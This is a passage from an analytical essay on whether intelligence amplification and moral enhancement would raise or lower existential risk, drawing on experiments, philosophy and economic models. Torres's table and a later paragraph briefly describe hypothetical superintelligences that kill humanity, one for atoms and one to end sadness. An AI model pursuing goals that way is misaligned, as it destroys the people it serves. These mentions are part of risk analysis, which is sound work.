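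Ability mattered less in two other versions of the experiment. In the stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains by abandoning successful cooperation, both groups cooperated well. When the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma was lowered to 50 percent, the higher scorers lost most of their advantage, and both groups cooperated rarely, apart from one unusual session. With two rounds on average, successful cooperation gains only 21 points over defection, while the possible loss is still 13. Cooperating is now worthwhile only if a player thinks there is at least about a 38 percent chance of meeting a cooperator. Greater intelligence seems to help people see and pursue the long-term benefits of cooperation, but only if those benefits are large enough.

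The economist Garett Jones found a similar pattern in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), which collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from American colleges between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. This is weaker evidence, because Jones used college averages instead of the players' own scores, and selective colleges differ from others in wealth and much else. The experiment by Proto and colleagues avoids some of these problems, since its players all came from one university and played the same games.

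Lower scorers did better when they played with higher scorers. Cooperation was about 14 percent higher in mixed sessions than in sessions with lower scorers alone. The higher scorers did not seem to exploit the others, as both groups earned similar amounts by the end. This matters for enhancement because a moderate number of able people might improve cooperation for everyone.

But those players did not know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because players with higher scores trusted partners with lower scores less. In one version of another game, where the two players prefer different outcomes, the higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they liked best. If only some people were enhanced, and everyone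 knew who they were, the two groups might cooperate with each other less than the mixed sessions suggest.

States and AI companies also face conditions that the students did not. The students always saw whether a partner had defected, and the worst result was a few lost points. A government can hide a weapons programme for years, and retaliation cannot deter a violation that nobody detects. One defection could also start a war that leaves no later chance to cooperate. More intelligent diplomats might value a treaty's long-term benefits more, but they would still need inspectors to check whether the other side was keeping it.

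### Ability and the quality of government

Roko and Sandberg hoped that a more intelligent public would produce better government. The study that Sandberg cited, Rindermann's *Relevance of Education and Intelligence for the Political Development of Nations* (2008), compares whole countries. More democratic countries tend to have higher test scores, but this alone cannot show which causes which. Rindermann therefore used a cross-lagged design, which measures both things at two different times. In its simplest form there are two equations, where D is democracy, A is ability, and 1 and 2 are the earlier and later dates:

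D₂ = a × D₁ + b × A₁

A₂ = c × A₁ + d × D₁

The number b measures how well earlier ability predicts later democracy among countries that started out equally democratic. The number d measures how well earlier democracy predicts later ability among countries that started out with equal ability. If b is large and d is small, ability probably came first. Rindermann used this method to find that education and ability mattered more than national income.

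The most obvious objection is that good government raises test scores. A government that answers to voters may build more schools and clinics, and healthy children who attend school do better on tests. The cross-lagged design reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose a country had honest courts and good schools in 1960, but its democracy rating for that year did not fully reflect them. Its pupils' high scores would partly reflect good institutions, and if the country later became more democratic, the estimated effect of ability on democracy would be too large. Some third factor, such as trade or the end of a war, could also have raised scores first and democracy afterwards.

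National scores are also poor data. Few countries have tested large representative samples for decades, and a government may choose where the testing takes place. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT's follow-up on the possible harms of amplification, gives the example of China, where an estimate based on schools in Shanghai and Beijing would be too high for the whole country. Such errors matter a great deal when the sample consists of countries rather than thousands of individuals.

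Rindermann's result fits the idea that education and ability help sustain democracy, and they very likely help at least a little. But it is only weak evidence that raising adults' intelligence would improve a government, and it isn't evidence that doing so would reduce existential risk. Democracies can also develop dangerous weapons, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bombs.

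### Millions of able people, and few who work on the gravest risks

Another commenter on the same essay argued that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them are trying to reduce existential risk from AI. Ten years earlier, one could have said that they had never thought about it, but in the commenter's view that no longer explained their inaction by 2026. If the commenter is right, amplifying intelligence would not relieve the main shortage, which is of strategic competence, and might create more strategic problems.

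The number is uncertain. It is based on a world average IQ of 100, which is the average for rich countries. The estimate falls to about 1 million if the world average is 90, and a country-by-country calculation gave 7.5 million, which the commenter then revised downwards. The objection still holds, because even a million people is far more than the number who work on the problem.

Even if only a small share of very intelligent people work on existential risk from AI, that does not by itself show that intelligence and strategic competence are unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people in the world do this work and that half of them have an IQ above 145. If 7.5 million people have an IQ that high, 1 in 7,500 of them works on the problem, compared with 1 in 8 million of the other 8 billion people. Very intelligent people would then be about a thousand times more likely to work on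 it, although almost none of them would be doing so. Part of this difference would arise because employers in the field look for able people.

The objection is much stronger as a point about cost. If millions of people already have the ability to work on the problem but are doing something else, persuading a few thousand of them to change jobs may be cheaper than producing millions more. Some may have looked at the arguments and disagreed. Others may have found no paid work on it, and more intelligence would not create those jobs.

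TsviBT said he was still thinking about the question. He expected to conclude that amplification was very valuable, but that it was also important to influence other traits, perhaps through good parenting, and to improve the culture in which amplified children would grow up. This reply is sensible but makes a significant concession. If amplified people need the right upbringing and surroundings before they will work on the gravest risks, then part of the benefit comes from those conditions, which might also help people whose intelligence has not been amplified.

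### What has to come from training and institutions

Scientists deciding whether to alter a flu virus to see if it could spread more easily need to estimate the chance that it escapes the laboratory. This is a hard technical problem, and more intelligent scientists would probably do it better. But they might not notice that ten years without an accident is weak evidence about the chance of a rare one. Training can help, as can a checklist that makes them ask how often such laboratories have accidents. The checklist works because somebody identified the error in advance, so the scientists do not have to notice it themselves.

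The scientists also want to run the experiment, and the evidence on myside bias gives little reason to think that greater intelligence would make them judge their own work more fairly. Reviewers who gain nothing from the project would be a better safeguard, if they have the power to refuse it.

A laboratory's refusal achieves little if a rival goes ahead. For both to hold back, they would need to deal with each other repeatedly and be able to check that the other was keeping its word. Their governments would also have to agree to inspections. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT suggests that persuading the public and policymakers may depend less on new ideas than on time and patient explanation, which a higher IQ doesn't necessarily provide.

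The same essay lists qualities that AI alignment research may need more than AI development does, including patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas. TsviBT thinks these may depend less on IQ than technical problem-solving does. If so, they are hard to increase with the methods used to raise IQ. A clinic can select embryos for variants associated with IQ because researchers have tested large numbers of people, but there is no comparable test of wisdom. For now, teachers, colleagues and employers would have to encourage these qualities in everyone, including amplified people.

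## Greater ability without better motives

Good motives, like patience and humility, may not increase with intelligence. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this makes it dangerous to raise people's mental abilities (cognitive enhancement), and that doing so should not get ahead of improving their motives (moral enhancement). They expanded the argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Critics have since disputed nearly every step of the argument.

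### The case for improving motives first

The bioethicist John Harris has been one of their most persistent critics. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims with which they summed up their case in 2008. In outline, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly allows small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people.
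3. In a population as large as the world's, a few people are bound to want to do this, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
5. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem.

Persson and Savulescu supported the first claim with the Virginia Tech shooting of 2007, in which a student killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They thought people could almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris called this absurd. He argued that someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more lives in as little time, and that in 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) that such rescues require an emergency.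 Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever have the chance to save as many.

Persson and Savulescu are right about how often the two opportunities arise, but a rare opportunity can save a very large number of lives. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a World Health Organization vaccination campaign eradicated it in ten years. They answer that attackers who released the virus at major airports could kill as many people much faster. Vaccinating everyone against smallpox would also not protect them from Ebola.

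Their point about permanence is harder to answer. Defenders who prevent the end of all worthwhile life on Earth may have to do so again the next day, while a single failure would be permanent. If they had a 99 percent chance of succeeding each year, independent of other years, their chance of succeeding for a whole century would be only about 37 percent.

The rest of the argument depends on how many people could cause such harm and how many would want to. Nuclear weapons gave a handful of states the means to cause it. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) expect biological weapons to give many more people the means. They imagine terrorists altering smallpox much as the Australian researchers altered mousepox, and say a single person could make such a weapon. This is still a forecast, since nobody working alone has yet killed large numbers of people with a disease.

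They also worry about harm that people cause without malice. They think evolution suited human morality to small groups with simple tools, so people care most about their families, their friends and the near future. Billions of such people can damage the climate because each person's share of the damage feels negligible. A general improvement in motives would help with this problem even if it missed some people, but it would help much less with a weapon that one person can use.

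In 2008, Persson and Savulescu claimed only that scientific progress was bad in one respect, not that it was bad on balance. They later speculated that it has been bad on balance ever since it gave people the means to destroy the world, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

### What moral enhancement is, and whether any exists

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* quotes the philosopher Tom Douglas's broad definition of a moral enhancement as an intervention that should leave a person with better motives, taken together, than they would otherwise have had. Persson and Savulescu focus on two motives, concern for others and a sense of justice. A fine that deters theft would not count, because people would obey to avoid paying it. Swimming lessons would not count either, even if they enabled someone to rescue a drowning child,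 because they improve the swimmer's ability without strengthening the wish to help.

Parents and schools have always tried to improve children's motives. The proposal's new element is the use of drugs, genetics or brain devices, and there is little evidence that these would work. Persson and Savulescu's main example is oxytocin, a hormone that can be taken as a nasal spray and increases trust, sympathy and generosity, but perhaps only towards members of a person's own group. In experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own race to save several others. Such a drug might make soldiers more loyal to one another without making them kinder to the enemy.

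They also mentioned drugs that maintain serotonin levels, but conceded in 2017 that the research was too new to judge its prospects. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* notes that hopes for such drugs extrapolate from a few studies. Brain stimulation has done no better, and *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that it would probably change people's tendencies in some moral decisions but not in others.

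Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that calling such effects moral enhancement assumes a disputed account of what it means to act morally. If a drug only had to make people feel or behave more agreeably, alcohol and ecstasy would also count as moral enhancers.

Persson and Savulescu argue that better methods are possible in principle because altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They cite evidence that women are more altruistic than men on average, and that identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice. This is weak support for a treatment, since height also has a biological basis and no pill makes adults taller.

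### Whether cognitive enhancement should wait

If moral enhancement does not yet exist, inventing it would take a great deal of science, as Fenton (2010) pointed out in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that science, so delaying cognitive enhancement until people were more moral would also delay moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu answered that they had never wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They asked why humanity could not have both, with scientists directing some of the faster research towards moral enhancement. This answer makes their position consistent but removes much of its practical force. They accept that effective moral enhancement may take decades to discover. If cognitive enhancement goes ahead in the meantime, greater ability will arrive before better motives, as they had warned.

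Fenton also criticised their attitude to risk. They had compared scientific advances to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replied that the gains would not be small for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Like Bostrom and Ord, she added that doing without enhancement has its own dangers, for example if only more able scientists could find a way to reverse climate change.

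Her second reply defeats the comparison, because people who refuse to enter a lottery keep their money, while humanity remains in danger if it refuses enhancement. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 10 percent without enhancement. If enhancement reduced this to 8 percent but added 1 percentage point through misuse, the total would be 9 percent and enhancement would be worth having. If misuse added 3 points, the total would be 11 percent and enhancement would increase the risk. Nobody knows the real figures, and the argument from misuse covers only the risk that enhancement adds.

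Harris objects that delay would cause deaths in any case, and describes the result as a "day-by-day accumulation of premature death and suffering" (quoted in Gordon and Ragonese, *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, 2022). This is a serious reason to want faster medicine, but it has little bearing on existential risk. A ten-year delay in curing a disease could lead to millions of deaths without making extinction any more likely.

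### Reasoning as a form of moral enhancement

Harris also denies that people need a separate technology for improving motives. He thinks education and general cognitive enhancement are the most reliable means of doing so. Racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs about other groups, and someone who reasons better is more likely to give those beliefs up. A drug that dulled people's aversions might weaken a racist's dislike of foreigners, but also everybody's horror of torture. Harris also fears that people who could no longer do wrong would lose their freedom, and that there would be no virtue in their doing right.

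Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, which Harris admits. More knowledge does not fix this, and therapists have not been able to reason psychopaths into caring about others. As for freedom, a kind person who could not bring herself to hurt a child is no less free than a cruel one. If a treatment made more people kind in this way, they would still act for reasons. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, adds that temptation often stops people from using the moral capacity they already have.

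The history of racism gives some support to each side. Harris credits its decline over the past century to education, knowledge, public disapproval and the law. Persson and Savulescu point to the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that hostility to outsiders can return quickly. Laws and public disapproval work partly by making prejudiced people behave better, even if their beliefs don't change. They can greatly improve a society and still leave a hostile minority, so they do not resolve the worry about weapons that a few people could use.

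Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of enhancement. They argue that cognitive enhancement should aim at everything that makes a mind good, including wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wicked person cannot have it. Moral improvement also involves thinking better. To be grateful, for instance, a person has to judge that somebody has done them a favour.

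This is plausible as a description of an ideal mind, but a drug or an embryo test does not supply wisdom just because the definition includes it. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. They would drop the two labels and ask whether each enhancement would lead people to treat one another better, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely.

### Giving ability to a chosen few first

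Gordon and Ragonese propose pursuing both kinds of enhancement in two stages. At first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancers, and only after psychological screening. The second stage would begin once they had found a safe and effective moral enhancer. It would be voluntary and available to everyone, but only those who had taken it could receive cognitive enhancement.

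One of the researchers might want to destroy humanity, but Gordon and Ragonese reply that this is far less likely in a small, carefully chosen group than in the whole population. Screening a small group would also flag fewer harmless people. If a test wrongly flags 1 harmless person in 100, a programme with 1,000 candidates would lose about ten good researchers, which it could tolerate, whereas testing everybody on Earth would flag about 80 million harmless people. Designing the test is the harder problem, because so few people have seriously tried to destroy humanity that psychologists have little evidence about which traits predict it.

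They also admit that the enhancers might leak to the public, but they think going without moral enhancement would be more dangerous. Both risks are unknown, and their judgement depends on the researchers finding something that works.

The second stage has a different weakness. Someone planning an attack could take the moral enhancer just to qualify for the cognitive one, hoping it would have no effect. To keep such people out, the treatment would have to work on those who least wanted it to. A trial showing an average improvement among volunteers would not establish that. The entry requirement also assumes that regulators can withhold the extra ability. They could do this with a prescription drug, but not with an open-weight AI model that anyone can download.

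### Catastrophe by error and by intent

So far the dispute has mostly concerned people who want to do harm, but well-meaning people can also cause harm by accident. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, distinguishes catastrophes that people cause by error from those they cause on purpose, and thinks far more people could cause one by error. Even professionals make mistakes, as when a laboratory at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu. If millions of hobbyists had the equipment to alter viruses, such accidents would become much more common.

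Even a deliberate attack can do more harm than the attacker intended. A state might use nuclear weapons to defeat its rivals but misjudge how many explosions would cause a nuclear winter.

To find out who might cause a catastrophe deliberately, Torres imagines a world in which everybody has a doomsday button. A person who pressed it to bring about extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's. That excludes most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it afterwards, or at least want their own group to. Torres knows of no notable group that has wanted both mass suicide and the death of everyone else. Permanent collapse or permanent tyranny does not require both wishes, so more agents might aim for one of these. Torres sorts the possible agents into five types:

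| Agent | One of Torres's examples | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible | Extinction, because human bodies contain useful atoms |
| Idiosyncratic actor | The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 | Extinction, if such hatred extended to everyone |
| Ecoterrorist | A group that spreads a virus that infects only humans | Extinction, or the end of industrial society |
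| Religious terrorist | Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that expected a final world war | A war from which civilisation might not recover |
| Rogue state | North Korea, if it became a world government | Permanent tyranny |

Torres is confident that the Columbine attackers would have pressed the button. But pressing a button takes a second, while making a virus might take months of patient work, during which a person could lose interest or attract police attention. Even with a whole organisation, Aum Shinrikyo killed only 12 people in its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. The difficulty of the work currently protects everyone from many people with terrible motives, and greater ability would reduce that protection.

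Intelligence probably affects error and intent differently. An essay in Slate predicts that cognitive enhancement would make fatal mistakes less common, based on the same kind of evidence as the Scottish survey. Torres was less hopeful in 2016, noting that humans, the most intelligent animals, caused climate change. Like Klotz's paradox, this compares humans with other species, so it does not show that more intelligent people would make more mistakes with the tools they already have.

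The evidence on intent is mixed. The Slate essay describes the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that violence has declined partly because people have become better at abstract reasoning, which helps them see other people's perspectives. Better reasoning might weaken the hatred of a religious terrorist who had never understood the people he wanted to kill, but it would do less to change someone who already understood them.

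### A highly able terrorist

Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, was a Harvard-educated mathematician. As the Slate essay points out, his writing about the dangers of technology was good enough to influence Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kaczynski wanted to destroy the economic and technological basis of modern society. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that did this, though killing everyone was not his goal.

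Harris's explanation of racism does not fit ecoterrorism well. An ecoterrorist may be right about how much damage people have done to the natural world, and someone else can believe the same facts and campaign for nature reserves. They differ in how much they value human lives and in what they will do to strangers for a cause, and neither of these follows from the facts.

Carter and Gordon might say that Kaczynski lacked wisdom. He probably did, but his high IQ had not made him wise, and a higher one would not have either. More ability might have made him a more effective bomber.

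One man's case shows that high intelligence is not enough to remove a destructive motive. It cannot show how intelligence affects motives on average, and greater intelligence may well make most people less violent. But even if motives improved on average, the world could be in more danger. If enhancement halved the share of people with destructive motives but made ten times as many people able to act on them, about five times as many people would have both the motive and the ability.

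Moral enhancement could make someone like Kaczynski more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu think people should care about all sentient beings, including animals and future generations. An ecoterrorist who sees humanity as a threat to every other species would then care even more about those species, and a stronger sense of justice might make him angrier with the people he blames. Persson and Savulescu also question the common belief that doing harm is worse than letting it happen, but that belief helps stop people from killing some to save others.

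The same could happen to a person who felt other people's suffering so strongly that ending all human life seemed merciful. Torres describes a superintelligence that makes this mistake. Its goal is to eliminate human sadness, and it kills everyone so that nobody is left to be sad.

Persson and Savulescu would reply that stronger motives must work with moral reasoning, which settles what people ought to do. But this reasoning can go wrong, and a person with stronger moral feelings will act on the wrong conclusion with more determination. More sympathy would still improve somebody who hated his schoolmates. The treatment's effect therefore depends on who takes it, and regulators would need to know what that person believed as well as how much he cared.

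### The motives a holder would need

A holder of great ability would at least need to not want to destroy or permanently dominate humanity. The holder's concern for others would have to reach beyond their own group, or it could be as limited as the sympathy that oxytocin produces. That concern would also have to withstand temptation, since people often do what they know is wrong. The holder would need enough self-doubt to accept being stopped, as Kaczynski's case illustrates. A sincere person who is sure of being right and answers to nobody can be as dangerous as a malicious one. These motives would not prevent accidents, so the holder would also have to be careful.

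Having these motives on average is not enough if one holder could cause a disaster alone. The average matters most when many people have to act together, as when voters decide whether to pay for cleaner energy. A treatment that made 99 percent of voters more concerned about future generations would probably change the result of that vote, but it would be a poor defence against a virus that one person could make if the remaining 1 percent included someone who wanted to make it.

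Making moral enhancement compulsory would reach more of these people, and Persson and Savulescu do not rule out imposing it without consent. But whoever imposed it would have the power to change other people's motives, which is itself a dangerous capability. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), a post from Savulescu's own research centre, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, objects that people would have to design the programme before it had improved them, so their moral defects would influence its rules. The same problem would affect the God Machine, an imaginary computer that Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. It would predict people's decisions and prevent the atrocious ones, but somebody would first have to decide which decisions were atrocious.

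Persson and Savulescu accept that people could misuse moral enhancement. They expect it to become safer as more people become moral, and think that doing without it would also be a grave risk. Their position is reasonable only if the first people in charge are good enough, or if others can stop them when they are not.

People already rely on such checks. Persson and Savulescu mention that pilots, doctors and chefs can endanger hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing that power. An airline does not have to assume that every pilot is good, because a second pilot in the cockpit can object, call for help or take the controls. Likewise, a group with a dangerous capability can survive a bad member if no member can use the capability alone. A person who could make a deadly virus at home would have no colleague to stop him, so everyone else's safety would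 depend on his motives.

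## Which work is sped up, and in what order

Most scientists do not want to harm anyone, but their work can still make the world more dangerous. If greater intelligence speeds up research in general, its effect on existential risk depends on what researchers are working on and which results come first.

### When danger and protection grow together

Suppose that the risk of an existential catastrophe in any year is proportional to dangerous capability divided by protective capability:

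yearly risk = k × D ÷ P

D might stand for people's ability to make deadly viruses and P for their ability to detect and treat them, while k is a constant. If greater intelligence raises D and P by 20 percent each, the risk stays the same. If it raises D by 20 percent and P by only 10 percent, the risk rises by about 9 percent, because 1.2 ÷ 1.1 is about 1.09. If it raises D by 10 percent and P by 20 percent, the risk falls by about 8 percent.

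Small differences in growth rates compound. If D grew by 20 percent and P by 10 percent every decade, the yearly risk would be about 55 percent higher after fifty years. If the rates were swapped, it would be about 35 percent lower.

The model is crude, because a vaccine that worked against every flu virus might remove a danger altogether, and some weapons may have no defence. But it shows that supporters of enhancement have to explain why P would grow faster than D. Bostrom's 1 percent drug would leave the risk unchanged if it made both weapons scientists and safety scientists 1 percent more productive, however many there were of each.

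Bostrom made a similar point in 2002, in a passage that *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes and criticises. He wrote that developments helping attackers and defenders equally are neutral for security, though they may still help against natural dangers. He made an exception for developments in countries "we identify as responsible", which would gain an advantage over potential enemies. This exception depends on judging correctly which countries are responsible, and rival countries will each tend to choose themselves.

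### Differential technological development

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the policy because he doubted that bans would work. If a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, since a single violation could kill everyone. Governments can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

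Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans, since a door lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition stopped or delayed some nuclear technology by making it expensive to develop, without a direct ban. Monopolies can also slow the spread of a technology. ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up with ASML.

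To choose which work to speed up, governments would have to know which technologies protect people, and informed observers often disagree. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme feared that the missile shield, though it looked purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can help an attacker who has immunised his own side. Nielsen has heard some people say brain implants are obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others say they are obviously dangerous, because governments or companies could use them to control people. Bostrom listed surveillance among the protective technologies, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

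Experts can misjudge even the immediate effects of a technology. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Although the designers underestimated the size of the explosion, they did know that a hydrogen bomb was dangerous.

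The objection is convincing for technologies with many uses, including most forms of intelligence enhancement, but much weaker for narrow ones. Nielsen accepts that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and he recommends that independent groups regularly reassess the doubtful cases. The policy also does not have to work forever. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's view that prohibiting technology is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age", but suggests that even a few years of differential development could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

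### State risk and transition risk

If protection can't be made to come first, speed alone may still help. Whether it does depends on the kind of risk.

A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. Suppose that nuclear arsenals create a 0.2 percent chance of existential catastrophe every year. Over 100 years, the total chance is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If faster progress led to a way of removing the danger after 50 years, the total would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

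This is mainly a reason to hurry past human-made dangers, because the natural risk is small. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or less than about 0.01 percent a century.

A transition risk comes from going through a change once, such as building the first superhuman AI. (*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom calls this step risk, while the philosopher Toby Ord calls it transition risk.) Reaching the change in half the time does not halve this risk, because the risk depends on how well people have prepared, and they may prepare less well if they hurry.

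When both kinds of risk are present, waiting another year is worthwhile if the year's preparation reduces the transition risk by more than the year's state risk adds. Suppose that a successful transition would end a state risk of 0.2 percent a year, and that the transition now has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If preparation removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year, the first year of waiting removes one percentage point of transition risk and adds 0.2 points of state risk. The total risk is lowest after about 15 years, when the transition risk is about 2 percent and the accumulated state risk about 3 percent, for a total of 5 percent instead of 10. But if the state risk were 2 percent a year, waiting would increase the total from the start.

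*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the same kind of trade-off, and its author was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. People who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk. Spreading AI safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since a technique that made a system somewhat safer could also lead a selfish developer to release it sooner.

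### Faster growth as a way to safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner extended the case for speed to technology as a whole. In the simplest version of their economic model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, A. If δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level and v(A) is the speed at which technology is advancing, the total risk is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ v(A) dA

and the chance of long-term survival is e⁻ˣ, with this total X as the exponent. A civilisation that passes through every level twice as fast spends half as long at each and halves X. It meets the dangerous levels sooner, so the risk may rise for a time, but it also leaves them sooner.

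The calculation helps only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress wouldn't prevent one either, because a civilisation that stays at a level with even a slight yearly risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the yearly risk, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

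Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk could eventually fall towards zero because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. A poor society has urgent uses for its money and accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The paper describes this as an existential risk Kuznets curve, using economists' term for a pattern in which a quantity first rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

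Whether the yearly risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as γ. If γ is above 1, long-term survival is possible. Otherwise people never sacrifice enough for safety, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. In their illustration, the yearly risk is now about 0.1 percent and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

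The main assumption is that everything relevant to risk moves forward together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1 ÷ (1 + t)², which falls on a fixed timetable as protective tools improve over t years. If dangerous technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If faster research makes it grow like (1 + t)¹·⁵, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that the total is infinite, and this lasting imbalance makes a catastrophe certain. In the ratio model, by contrast, a small imbalance raises the risk by a few percent.

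The Kuznets curve also depends on governments spending sensibly on safety. A commenter in the 2019 discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that even rich states may build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. The nuclear arms race supports this objection, since the United States was the richest country in the world when it built most of its warheads. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the later fall in risk might never come if AI systems' values became fixed before people realised that growth was dangerous.

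According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when technology is the more likely source. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it answers his criticism.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more cautious about transition risk. If each new technology brings a fixed chance of disaster, developing the same technologies faster leaves the total risk unchanged, while developing several at once could raise or lower it. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a poor one for raising intelligence, because intelligence doesn't speed everything up equally. Greater intelligence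 could make designing a virus faster, but researchers would still have to wait as long to see whether a vaccine protected the people in a trial.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom applied his policy to two technologies that he expected to be dangerous, superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual atoms. He feared that such machines might copy themselves and spread before anyone had a defence, and he argued that superintelligence should come first. It could advise governments and speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would follow soon after the dangerous machines. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, and people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence whichever came first.

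Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the order Bostrom prefers, and reduces the nanotechnology risk to 1 percent, the total falls to about 21 percent.

But superintelligence is a transition risk, so its danger depends on when it comes. Even if people must face it eventually, they may be safer facing it later, when they are better prepared. If the years spent on nanotechnology gave them time to halve the risk from superintelligence to 10 percent, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, slightly less than with Bostrom's order.

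Nielsen adds that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped people build the dangerous machines more than the defences against them. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, though he is coming to think it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies. The argument about order is sound if the first superintelligence is safe and its holders use it for defence. The argument would then also apply to engineered viruses, which now seem a nearer threat than self-copying machines.

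### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom returned to timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that asked when superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejected the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

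In his first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence at once or never. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch times 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any extinction risk below about 97 percent.

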